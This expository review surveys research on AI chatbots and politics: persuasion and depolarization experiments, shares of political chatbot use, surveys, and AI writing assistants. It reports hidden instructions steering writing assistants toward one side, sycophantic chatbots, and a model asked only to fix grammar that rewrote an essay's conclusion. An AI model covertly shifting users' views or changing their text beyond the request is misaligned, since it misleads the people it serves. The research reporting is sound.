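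In August 2025, Walter ran a second trial, on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. He compared the chatbot with a conversation with a person from the opposite side, who would earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's opinion, and with just reading the list of arguments. According to the paper's abstract, all three methods reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points. The fall was largest among participants who read the list, and the fall among those who talked to a person was small enough to be due to chance, but the differences between the methods could also be due to chance. No group answered the question twice without any treatment in between, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

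Participants enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for learning and trust. Opinions moved less in chatbot conversations that contained more arguments. If a chatbot does no better than a page of text, its effect probably comes from the arguments on the page. Walter chose those arguments because they supported moderate positions, and someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question about immigration wouldn't necessarily get them.

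In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, Hruschka and Appel (2026, *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*) had GPT-4o-mini argue against the political view on which each participant was most extreme. People who received these counterarguments ended up less extreme than those who had a pleasant chat about a nonpolitical topic. When the chatbot also acknowledged other views and asked questions, people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them. This warmth seems to have come from the manner of the conversation, since argument alone did not produce it.

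### Changing how people see the other side

A chatbot can also reduce polarization without changing anyone's opinion on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which played a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. The chatbot's party and stance were assigned at random, so some conversations were what people would expect, such as a Republican agreeing with a Republican, and others were not, such as a Democrat agreeing with a Republican.

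Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization as the difference between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. They also measured perceived issue polarization, which is how far apart people think the two parties are on an issue. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower and perceived issue polarization was 9.6 points lower than when a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed. The abstract describes the second result as a reduction in "issue polarization", but participants only thought the parties were closer together, and their own positions hardly changed.

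Disagreement from a member of one's own party reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, mostly because people came to like their own party less. This measure can therefore fall even if people dislike the other party just as much as before. All these figures are comparisons with a conversation with an agreeing member of one's own party, and no group went without a political conversation. If the agreeing conversation made people slightly more partisan, the figures overstate how much the other conversations reduced polarization.

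When 82% of the participants returned at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people whose own side had disagreed with them saw more distance between themselves and their party.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,960 partisans. They had a chatbot play a typical member of the other party, without scripting its views. In one study, Democrats posed as policy researchers and spent ten minutes asking a chatbot playing a Republican for its views on environmental policy. They then rated Republicans at 29 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 among people who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders.

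Part of the explanation may be that Democrats had the wrong idea about Republicans. In another of the studies, Democrats guessed that the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican was mildly in favour. The chatbot also understated how green Republicans are, but by less than the Democrats did, and people whose guesses improved most also warmed most to Republicans. The team's analysis of the conversations suggests that information mattered more than friendliness. Hruschka and Appel's result about manner is firmer, though, because they assigned the chatbot's manner at random.

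The warmth mostly faded within a week. In a study of 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised it by 9.8 points over the control group, but a week later the difference was 1.0 point, which could be chance. Another analysis, better suited to ratings that cluster near zero, found about a fifth of the effect remaining. Changes in policy opinion have lasted better, both in Walter's first trial and in the UK persuasion experiments. Feelings probably fade faster because people go back to hearing about the other party every day, but few will hear much more about the level of aid to Ukraine.

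One study tested behaviour by having participants choose, after a short chat, between three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and three minutes reflecting on their own death. Of those who had discussed immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Participants had to do what they chose, which makes this better evidence than a rating, but they chose straight after the chat, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

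### Would people have these conversations anyway?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that committed partisans "may be unlikely to voluntarily seek out such interactions outside controlled settings". Their data support this concern. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and those who talked with any other chatbot were less willing to have a similar discussion again. However, the researchers used the chatbot mainly as an experimental tool. Party and opinion usually go together in human partners, and a chatbot let the researchers vary one without the other.

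Lira Luttges and colleagues measured the reluctance directly. They repeatedly asked 608 partisans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and reflecting on death for a period, which they adjusted until the person was indifferent. The average was 9.7 minutes when the partner was human and 5.1 when it was a chatbot. People found the chatbot much easier to talk to, but on average they still rated three minutes with it as unpleasant as five minutes of thinking about dying. A minority with very strong aversions probably raised both averages, since most people in the later study preferred talking to a human opponent over thinking about death for the same amount of time.

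Some of these conversations are more likely than others to happen outside an experiment. People might well ask a chatbot what Republicans think about the environment, and the participants who did so were at least seeking information, although the researchers had given them the question. At home they would probably get a different answer, because a chatbot that hadn't been told to play a Republican would describe Republicans rather than speak as one. People seem much less likely to ask a chatbot to argue them towards the midpoint of a scale, as in Walter's trials, or to ask for an opponent who secretly agrees with them.

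An organization could set up such conversations on purpose. Walter mentions Braver Angels, a nonpartisan American citizens' movement that offers its members AI characters for practising difficult political conversations. People who join such a movement have presumably already decided to be patient with the other side. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest putting short conversations into news apps and social media, where they would reach people who haven't volunteered for anything, though those people could ignore them.

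## What do people ask chatbots for when the subject is politics?

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million real conversations and found that almost two-thirds of the political messages asked for information or an explanation. Fewer than one in ten gave an opinion or argued a point. In most of the experiments described so far, participants first had to state an opinion.

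The conversations come from three public datasets. The largest, WildChat, has about 3.2 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Its creators ran a public website where anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after agreeing that their conversations might be published. LMSYS-Chat has another million, collected from April to August 2023 on a free site where people could try out models and compare them. ShareChat has 129,337 conversations that users made public themselves through share links. These contain far more opinion than the conversations in the other two datasets.

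Zu counts a message as political if it concerns real public power or the business of governing. This includes elections, wars and court rulings, as well as questions about how a benefit works and complaints to government offices. It excludes fiction and office politics. A conversation counts as political if at least one of the user's messages is political.

By this definition, 3.3% of WildChat conversations and 3.9% of LMSYS-Chat conversations were political. Many had little to do with campaigns. One user asked how to transfer social insurance from another area when the online system didn't allow it. In WildChat, policy and legislation made up 18.7% of political conversations, and government services made up about the same share. Elections and voting, the subject of the experiments by Lin and colleagues, made up 4.8%. The UK experiments covered 707 issues and come closer to the usual range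 of policy topics, but they don't include practical questions such as how to fill in a form.

### How far to trust the labels

Zu used language models to classify the messages. A small model first removed those with no plausible political content. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labeled each remaining message separately, using the same instructions, for whether it was political, what it was about, what the user was trying to do and whether the user took a position. The main results use GPT's labels, with Claude's as a check. Neither model processed the chatbots' replies, so the study can't show what answers people got.

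Zu checked the labels against 3,000 hand-coded messages. Human coders agreed with 77% of GPT's "political" labels (the precision), and GPT identified 92% of the messages the coders considered political (the recall). Zu concludes that the measure is more likely to include doubtful cases than to miss real ones.

That is true of the 3,000 messages, but the sample deliberately included a much larger share of political and borderline messages than ordinary traffic does. It also included 810 messages that the small model had thrown out, and the coders judged about nine of them (1.1%) political. This miss rate matters because the small model threw out most of the data, and 1% of all messages is a lot compared with a political share of 3% or 4%. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower than Zu's figure.

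The models had more trouble identifying what users were trying to do. GPT and the human coders chose the same purpose for 64% of the messages that both considered political. Some messages are hard for anyone to classify. One partly redacted message, which the paper lists as an example of information seeking, seems to assert that France almost never enforces its orders to leave the country. Errors like these could account for the difference between 13.0% and 11.8%, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 65% to 9%.

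### What people were trying to do

The table matches Zu's categories to the types of interaction introduced earlier. The shares are of 248,935 political messages from all three datasets.

| Zu's category | Share | Types of interaction it probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 64.7% | Seeking information, checking a claim, most requests for a recommendation |
| Writing or editing | 13.0% | User-directed advocacy, along with neutral drafting |
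| Document processing | 11.8% | Processing a document |
| Opinion or argument | 9.4% | Answering a stated position, and some user-directed advocacy |
| Agency or legal help, party work, mobilization | About 1% | A mixture |

Zu calls the top three categories practical, which is a little misleading. A letter opposing a ballot measure and a school essay on the Supreme Court both count as writing, though only the letter takes a political side. A question can also imply a view, as in "Why does the government let crime get so bad?"

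Zu's definition of political messages includes a lot of paperwork, but this explains little of why practical requests dominate. When Zu removed government services, document processing and help with agencies or the law, opinion, argument and mobilization together rose from 9.7% of political messages to 11.6%.

Zu also used models to record whether users revealed a political position, whatever they were asking for. Users did so in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations and 10.6% of LMSYS-Chat's. Across all three datasets, they did so in 11.6% of political conversations, which is about one in every 220 conversations on any subject. These conversations most resemble stated-position tests, although the chatbots in them had no instructions to change the user's mind.

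Longer conversations are more likely to include politics. In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more, and LMSYS-Chat shows a similar rise. Zu interprets this as evidence that people work through political problems over several messages. But a conversation counts as political if it contains just one political message, so longer conversations have more chances to count. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would count, roughly twice the share Zu found. Messages aren't independent, since people tend to stay on a subject, but the rise alone is weak evidence that politics makes conversations longer.

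Most real exchanges are short. About 84% of WildChat conversations have only one message from the user, and the political ones average 1.4 political messages. Participants in the UK persuasion experiments discussed a single issue for seven turns.

The political share of WildChat conversations also varies by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, and is somewhat higher in authoritarian countries than in democracies. This may be because people turn to chatbots where other information is scarce or censored, or because in places where few people use chatbots, those who do are unusually interested in politics. The persuasion experiments described earlier took place in the United States, the UK, Canada and Poland, so they did not cover the regions where politics makes up the largest share of use.

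### When the 2024 result came in

The mix of requests changes with events. Zu studied WildChat conversations from before and after 6 November 2024, when the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the U.S. presidential election. Interest in the election could build gradually because its date was known in advance, but news of the winner arrived within a few hours. Zu's method, a regression discontinuity in time, fits one trend line to the conversations before the announcement and another to those after it, then estimates the effect of the news as the jump between the two lines. Users outside the United States serve as a comparison because they heard the same news, but about another country's election.

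Among U.S. users, the share of political conversations in which someone took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Neither share changed detectably elsewhere. The tone of Americans who took a position also became more hostile, by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their positions became more extreme. Position-taking rose by the same 8.5 points in political conversations about subjects other than the election, so more talk about the election doesn't fully explain the increase.

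The timing is approximate. If Zu moves the cutoff six hours earlier, the rise in position-taking is almost as large, probably because people were already following the count. Moving it six hours later shrinks the rise to 2 points.

It is less clear whether Americans also talked about politics more. The political share of their conversations jumped by nearly 4 points under GPT's labels but rose only 0.2 points under Claude's. When Zu counted only conversations that both models labeled political, the jump was 4.2 points. Claude's total includes all of those conversations, so it could have stayed nearly flat only if the share that Claude alone labeled political fell by about 4 points at the same moment, and it isn't obvious why it would. The rise in position-taking is more reliable, at 8 to 9 points under all three sets of labels.

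Zu tracked conversations rather than individual users, so the same users may have become more opinionated overnight, or more opinionated people may have visited the site. The length and language of conversations didn't change at the cutoff, which is weak evidence against a change in who was using the site. Zu also found no jump in total traffic, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out even a severalfold change. Either way, stated-position tests resemble real use more closely in the days after an election than in a quiet month.

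### Claude's users in 2026

Companies have records of far more conversations than the public datasets contain. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes totals from its records in a series called the Economic Index. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post in the Free Systems newsletter, uses the release for April and May 2026 to study political conversations. About 0.5% of U.S. conversations were mainly about politics and public records, which ranked 66th out of 189 subjects, level with home furnishing.

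In nearly half of these conversations, Claude gave an explanation, and in more than a fifth it gave an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Free Systems concludes that users want information rather than recommendations, but these categories describe what Claude produced, which isn't always what the user asked for. If someone asks whom to vote for and Claude lists the candidates' positions instead, the conversation presumably counts as an explanation.

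ChatGPT, at least, usually avoids recommending a candidate. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts a set of questions just before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of the questions asked for voting advice, and ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. If Claude also rarely recommends candidates, requests for advice could be much more common than 3%.

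Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and Anthropic's Economic Index data cover eight of them well enough to compare with states that voted later. In those eight, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. The difference is about 0.1 percentage points, which Free Systems describes as a rise of 20% at one point and 25% at another. Eight states is few, but only two of the 210 topics that Free Systems checked rose more in the May-primary states, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

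Free Systems then used Oregon, the state with the largest increase, as a rough guide to November and predicted that politics would reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of U.S. conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. A spring average is therefore a poor guide to how people use chatbots when they are about to vote. The size of the forecast's error for the whole month is still unknown, because Anthropic's figures cover one exceptional day and use a broader definition of politics.

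Most people were looking for information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But in judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh their options or decide. Lin and colleagues found much larger persuasive effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the presidential race, so people may be asking for the most help on subjects where their opinions are easiest to change. The Massachusetts chatbots had instructions to persuade, though, so we can't assume the effects would be the same for a voter who asks Claude for help with his ballot.

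Election-related use seems to have grown since 2024. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put it at less than 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the U.S. vote. These figures are averages over weeks and cover several products, some of them used worldwide, so comparing them with figures from a single Election Day exaggerates the growth. In about two-thirds of the 2024 election conversations, users asked for analysis or explanation.

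OpenAI has published nothing comparable for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions people asking where to vote and what the deadlines are, but doesn't include how many do. Its general usage data, described in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), sort messages into broad topics such as writing and technical help, with no category for politics. They also separate messages that ask for information, ask ChatGPT to produce something, or express views or feelings without requesting anything. Zu cites an earlier OpenAI study in which these made up 49%, 40% and 11% of messages. Zu's figure for opinion and mobilization in political messages, 9.7%, is close to that 11%. The categories don't match exactly, but there is no sign that people use chatbots to voice their views more when the subject is politics.

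### Why 0.5% and 3.9% can both be right

Zu's overall figure is 3.9% of conversations, about eight times the share Free Systems found. The two studies counted different things, as the table shows.

| Records | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, worldwide, 2023–25 | At least one message about public power or government | 3.3% |
| WildChat, North America only | The same | 2.3% |
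| WildChat, worldwide, elections only | Elections and voting as the main political topic | About 0.16% |
| Claude, U.S., April–May 2026 | Politics and public records as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Claude, U.S., Election Day 2026 | Touching on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |

The definition of politics makes the largest difference. In WildChat, the share falls from 3.3% to 0.16% (4.8% of the 3.3%) if only elections and voting count. Zu counts taxes and geopolitics as political, while Anthropic's data list them as separate topics. Taxes alone made up 0.34% of Claude conversations in April. Anthropic also sorts conversations by main subject, so a long chat about moving house that includes one question on visa rules would probably count as political for Zu but not for Anthropic.

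The users differ too. The most common subjects on Claude in the United States were business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business. Heavy use for work makes the political share smaller even if people ask just as many political questions. The periods also differ, since Zu's data cover more than two years, including a presidential election, while the Economic Index release covers two months in which most states had no election.

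### From conversations to people

The percentage of conversations that are about politics can be much lower than the percentage of people who use chatbots for politics. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 10 of the 2,000 conversations, or 0.5%, are about politics. If ten people had one each, 10% of the group used the chatbot for politics that month. If one person had all ten, 1% did. And if ten new people had one each every month, 60% of the group would have done so after six months, while the share of conversations stayed at 0.5%.

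Surveys measure people directly but rely on their memory. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a representative survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% said they had used one to look for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

The share of American adults who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Estimates of how many use them for politics depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates for election information that range from 8% of adults, in the same Pew report, to 40%, in a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

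Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) shows how question wording can affect survey results. In March 2026, the polling firm asked 1,000 American adults why they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 56% chose the answer that they never did. The other 44% is close to the 49% Pew found use chatbots for any purpose. Together, the two figures suggest that about nine in ten chatbot users consult them about politics, but it's hard to believe that so many do so regularly. A question about reasons assumes that people do this, and someone who has done it only once can easily choose a reason.

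About 24% of adults said they used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, 23% to learn more about a current issue, and 8% to gather information to win an argument. Checking claims is therefore one of the most common political uses people report, but Zu's data doesn't separate it from other information seeking.

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Among those who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress, the people a campaign would most want to reach, 9% said they were likely to. These undecided voters were also less inclined to look for information anywhere else, so they seem to avoid political information in general rather than chatbots in particular.

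In the same poll, 62% planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often places a summary written by a language model above its results, so many of these people may read a chatbot-like answer without opening a chatbot. Chatbot usage logs don't include them.

### What the records leave out

WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their conversations. People who held unpopular opinions or feared their government had good reason to keep quiet or use another service, so the dataset may understate how often people take positions in private. The site also attracted people willing to give up some privacy to use a chatbot, and they may differ from people who use ChatGPT on their phones.

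Company records don't have this problem, but the company decides what outsiders learn from them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in an account of a research pilot, that the analyses AI companies publish often address the company's questions instead of the researchers' own. In the pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, but never saw any of the conversations. Two groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations from the ordinary chat service, and the third analysed a similar number from Claude's coding tool.

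The researchers used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a list of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. For questions with fixed answers, the tool counts how often Claude chose each one. For open-ended questions, an algorithm groups similar answers into clusters and Claude describes each cluster. To protect users' privacy, the tool drops any cluster with too few users or conversations. Anthropic's staff review the descriptions and counts before the researchers receive them.

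This lets outsiders study ordinary use without exposing anyone, but it adds errors that they have little chance of catching. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, so a cluster's size is an unreliable measure of how common something is. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although about 10% cover several topics. Claude also answers questions about a conversation even when it contains no relevant information. If a researcher asked for each user's political leaning without offering "unclear" as an answer, Claude would assign one even to a user who had only requested a soup recipe.

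Dropping small clusters is a particular problem for politics. If 0.5% of 250,000 conversations are political, that leaves 1,250 to divide among elections, immigration, courts and everything else. A rare but important use, such as asking for help writing hundreds of partisan comments, might be too small to appear. Anthropic also removed or edited some clusters, mostly those that described how users got around its safeguards. These accounted for less than 5% of conversations in each study. The pilot left out business accounts and software that connects to Claude directly, so it would have missed a campaign's own chatbot.

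In the pilot, the researchers tested their questions on WildChat first because they couldn't check Claude's answers against private conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Zu's percentages come mostly from WildChat, so they may not apply to people who use a chatbot mainly for work.

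None of the three groups studied politics, but two had findings relevant to persuasion. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word. In a directed-persuasion test, the researcher sets the direction. If political conversations follow the general pattern, who sets the direction is one of the larger differences between tests and ordinary use.

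Oxford researchers found that users tended to push back when Claude refused a request or disagreed with them. These early results don't establish that people resist a chatbot that argues with them, or that the experiments succeeded only because participants felt obliged to listen. The results combine refusals with disagreements, and a user who insists on something false may have provoked the disagreement. Anthropic has validated the tool's descriptions of topics, but not its judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. People who push back also sometimes change their minds later.

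No usage log records what people thought before or after the chat. If the voter with the reservoir bond had used WildChat, Zu's models would have labelled his first message as information seeking and his second, two days later, as writing. The letter would show that he opposed the measure by then, but not whether the chatbot's explanation had turned him against it or he had already made up his mind when he asked.

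## What happens when users have a chatbot argue their own side?

In user-directed advocacy, people ask a chatbot to help them argue their own side. A woman preparing for a council meeting might ask for a two-minute speech against a new bus lane, and a man might ask for rebuttals to use on an uncle who thinks the last election was stolen. Someone else might ask for studies showing that rent control works, and the voter with the reservoir bond might ask for a letter to his representative. Some of these requests fall within the 13% of political messages that Zu classed as writing or editing, but a request for studies probably counts as information seeking.

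In each case the user has picked the side, so no one is persuading them in the usual sense. The conversation may still make users surer of their view or change how they feel about people who disagree. It may also leave them with a text that doesn't quite match what they think.

### Why the average can miss it

Suppose half of a group of users start at 30 on an immigration scale and the other half at 70. Each user asks a chatbot to argue for the view they already hold, and each moves 3 points further from the average, to 27 or 73. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the two sides grows from 40 points to 46.

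If a control group also averages 50, the persuasive effect is zero. A researcher testing whether the chatbot moves people towards supporting more immigration would correctly report that it doesn't, but would miss that everyone in the chatbot group had moved.

To detect whether people's views harden, researchers have to record which side people are on before the conversation and count movement towards that side as positive. They also need a control group, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing happens in between. Without one, that drift could hide a 3-point shift towards people's original side.

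Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured the gap this way in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, though they studied advice rather than advocacy. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). With a version prompted to be more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

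Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the chatbot would push people apart. The actual result is a good reason to doubt that a flattering chatbot always hardens opinions. But someone who asks for advice hears at least some of the case against their leaning, which a speech against the bus lane would normally leave out. Most of the decisions also had little to do with politics. Conlon and Schwardmann report that in a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, ordinary chatbots did not affect attitudes on four polarized political issues, but explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes did.

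### Talking oneself into it

Older research on self-persuasion also gives reason to expect users' views to harden. Since Irving Janis and Bert King's role-playing experiments in 1954, psychologists have found that people who argue for an assigned position tend to move toward it. One explanation is that people look for arguments on the side they are defending and don't account for how one-sided their search was. Another is that they trust an argument more if they came up with it themselves.

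Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, so Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the effect at four international debating competitions. The organizers assigned debaters to a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked the debaters to judge facts related to the motion and to estimate how often their side would win in the other rooms, and paid them for accurate answers. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between charities, one of which favoured a side of the motion.

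Across 473 debaters and 19 motions, people were more likely to believe facts that suited their assigned side, and they thought its case was stronger. The difference between the two sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures, while the charity question showed only weak signs of the effect. An hour of debate didn't noticeably shrink the differences, although debaters listed more arguments for the other side afterward than before. The effects were about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies, so laboratory results may not apply directly to ordinary life.

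It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbot users. The debaters did their own thinking, and a user who leaves that to a chatbot may persuade himself less. But the chatbot can give him more arguments than he would have found in 15 minutes. He already holds the view, so his opinion can shift less toward it than that of a debater who drew the side she disagreed with.

Experiments on writing with AI come closer to how people use a chatbot to argue their own side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to suggest ways to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor the view either that social media is good or that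 it is bad.

People wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, yet both their posts and their answers in a later survey leaned towards the assistant's side. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. When the assistant agreed with the writer's likely opinion, only 10% of writers noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

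In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens, using the same topic and a similar assistant. They showed 19 writers a replay of their own sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 others. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they thought, so the writers judged and extended the assistant's ideas instead of producing their own. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Someone who chooses the side may therefore still leave the reasons to the chatbot. The voter might oppose the bond because of its cost, sign a letter that is mostly about fish, and then talk about fish the next time he discusses the bond.

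A newer set of experiments covered more political issues, including the death penalty and votes for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that, among more than 2,500 participants, those who wrote with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. That would be up to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly what chatbots achieved in the UK by arguing openly. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved, so this looks more like ordinary persuasion than self-persuasion. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

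In all of these writing experiments, however, the researchers chose which side the writing tool argued for, so this was directed persuasion. In early trials by Jakesch and colleagues, GPT-3 followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the team inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to steer it back. Without that instruction, the assistant would have been much closer to a real drafting tool, and the experiment would have tested what happens when people get help with their own case.

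The earlier persuasion experiments offer some indirect evidence. Walter's chatbot, which confirmed users' views, did little to make those views more extreme. But in the American election experiment, supporters who heard the case for their own candidate became slightly more likely to say they would vote. One-sided help may therefore affect what people do more than where they place themselves on a scale.

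### Feelings towards the other side

The most detailed experiment on arguing one's own side with a chatbot is by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They recruited 527 Americans and gave them a contested issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling. Fifty-eight wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view, and the other 469 argued with GPT-5.1.

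The chatbot conversations varied in three ways, making eight versions. People argued either for or against their own view. The chatbot treated the exchange either as a debate to win or as a discussion in search of common ground. Some people could earn a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it what it had missed. The researchers described the task as collecting data for AI training and set it up as a game in which an outspoken acquaintance at a party has just announced an opinion. A typical conversation took 16 minutes. Two weeks later, 350 people returned to do the same task on a different issue.

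The main outcome was how much better people rated those who agreed with them on the issue than those who disagreed. Arguing for one's own view reduced that difference by 0.27 standard deviations in discussions and 0.34 in debates. This reduction was 0.21 standard deviations larger than the reduction among people who argued against their own view. Zhu and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because playing devil's advocate in classroom debates tends to make students less polarized. People who argued their own side also moved further towards the other side's position on the issue.

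People who argued their own side with the chatbot clearly changed their positions more than people who wrote an own-side essay alone, by 0.43 standard deviations. Their advantage in feelings towards opponents, 0.33 standard deviations, fell just short of statistical significance. They also reported understanding the other side better in the moment than the essay writers did. But their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers', although 44% of answers had started at the maximum and could not rise.

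The bonus didn't improve feelings towards opponents. The chatbot's tone mattered mainly for people arguing against their own view, who warmed to the other side more in a discussion than in a debate. Between the two sessions, those people also became slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives, but the researchers treat this as something to study further because the comparison group had only ten people. The warmer feelings among people who argued their own side had disappeared by the second session. By then the questions were about opponents on a new issue, so it's unclear whether feelings about the first group of opponents lasted.

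As the table shows, the chatbot in this experiment always opposed the side the participant was arguing, so these results may not show that arguing your own side with a chatbot is good for you.

| Situation | The person argues for | The chatbot argues for |
|---|---|---|
| Own-side conversation | Their own view | The opposing view |
| Devil's-advocate conversation | The opposing view | The person's own view |
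| Drafting a letter with an assistant | Their own view | Their own view |

Zhu and colleagues think people softened partly because they heard the chatbot's counterarguments. Someone drafting a letter hears none without asking for them, so there is little reason to expect the same softening.

The devil's-advocate conversations may be more informative, because the chatbot argued for what people really believed. People in these conversations reported understanding the other side 0.53 standard deviations less well in the moment than people who wrote a devil's-advocate essay alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot defend their true opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. A drafting assistant could have a similar effect, but this result is weak evidence for that. Few people wrote essays, 17% of those told to argue against the chatbot didn't do so, and drafting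 a letter doesn't involve the odd experience of arguing against your own opinion and losing.

### What ends up on the page

A chatbot's draft can weaken the view it is meant to express. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without a chatbot, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of those 55 had it generate a large part of their essay. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot, a relative increase that would, for example, turn 30% into about 51%. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

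The experiment doesn't quite establish Abdulhai and colleagues' conclusion that the essays failed to convey what people thought, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users.

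The team's second test also avoids it. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three newer models revise the same drafts the students had revised. The models changed the essays much more than the students did, mostly towards support for the cars. In one example, a writer had concluded that America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, rewrote the conclusion so that readiness was a matter of introducing the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The team measured the overall shift with software that turns texts into numbers, which can pick up changes in style as well as meaning, so the examples are clearer evidence that conclusions changed.

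In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found drift in the other direction. For each political proposal they were shown in the main study, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit the AI's version. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

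Readers saw writers who had AI help as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100, but also as less angry. Readers' impressions were also less accurate, judged against what writers had said about themselves. The distortion was smaller when the model started from a full paragraph, but it didn't disappear. Writers could have corrected it, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways.

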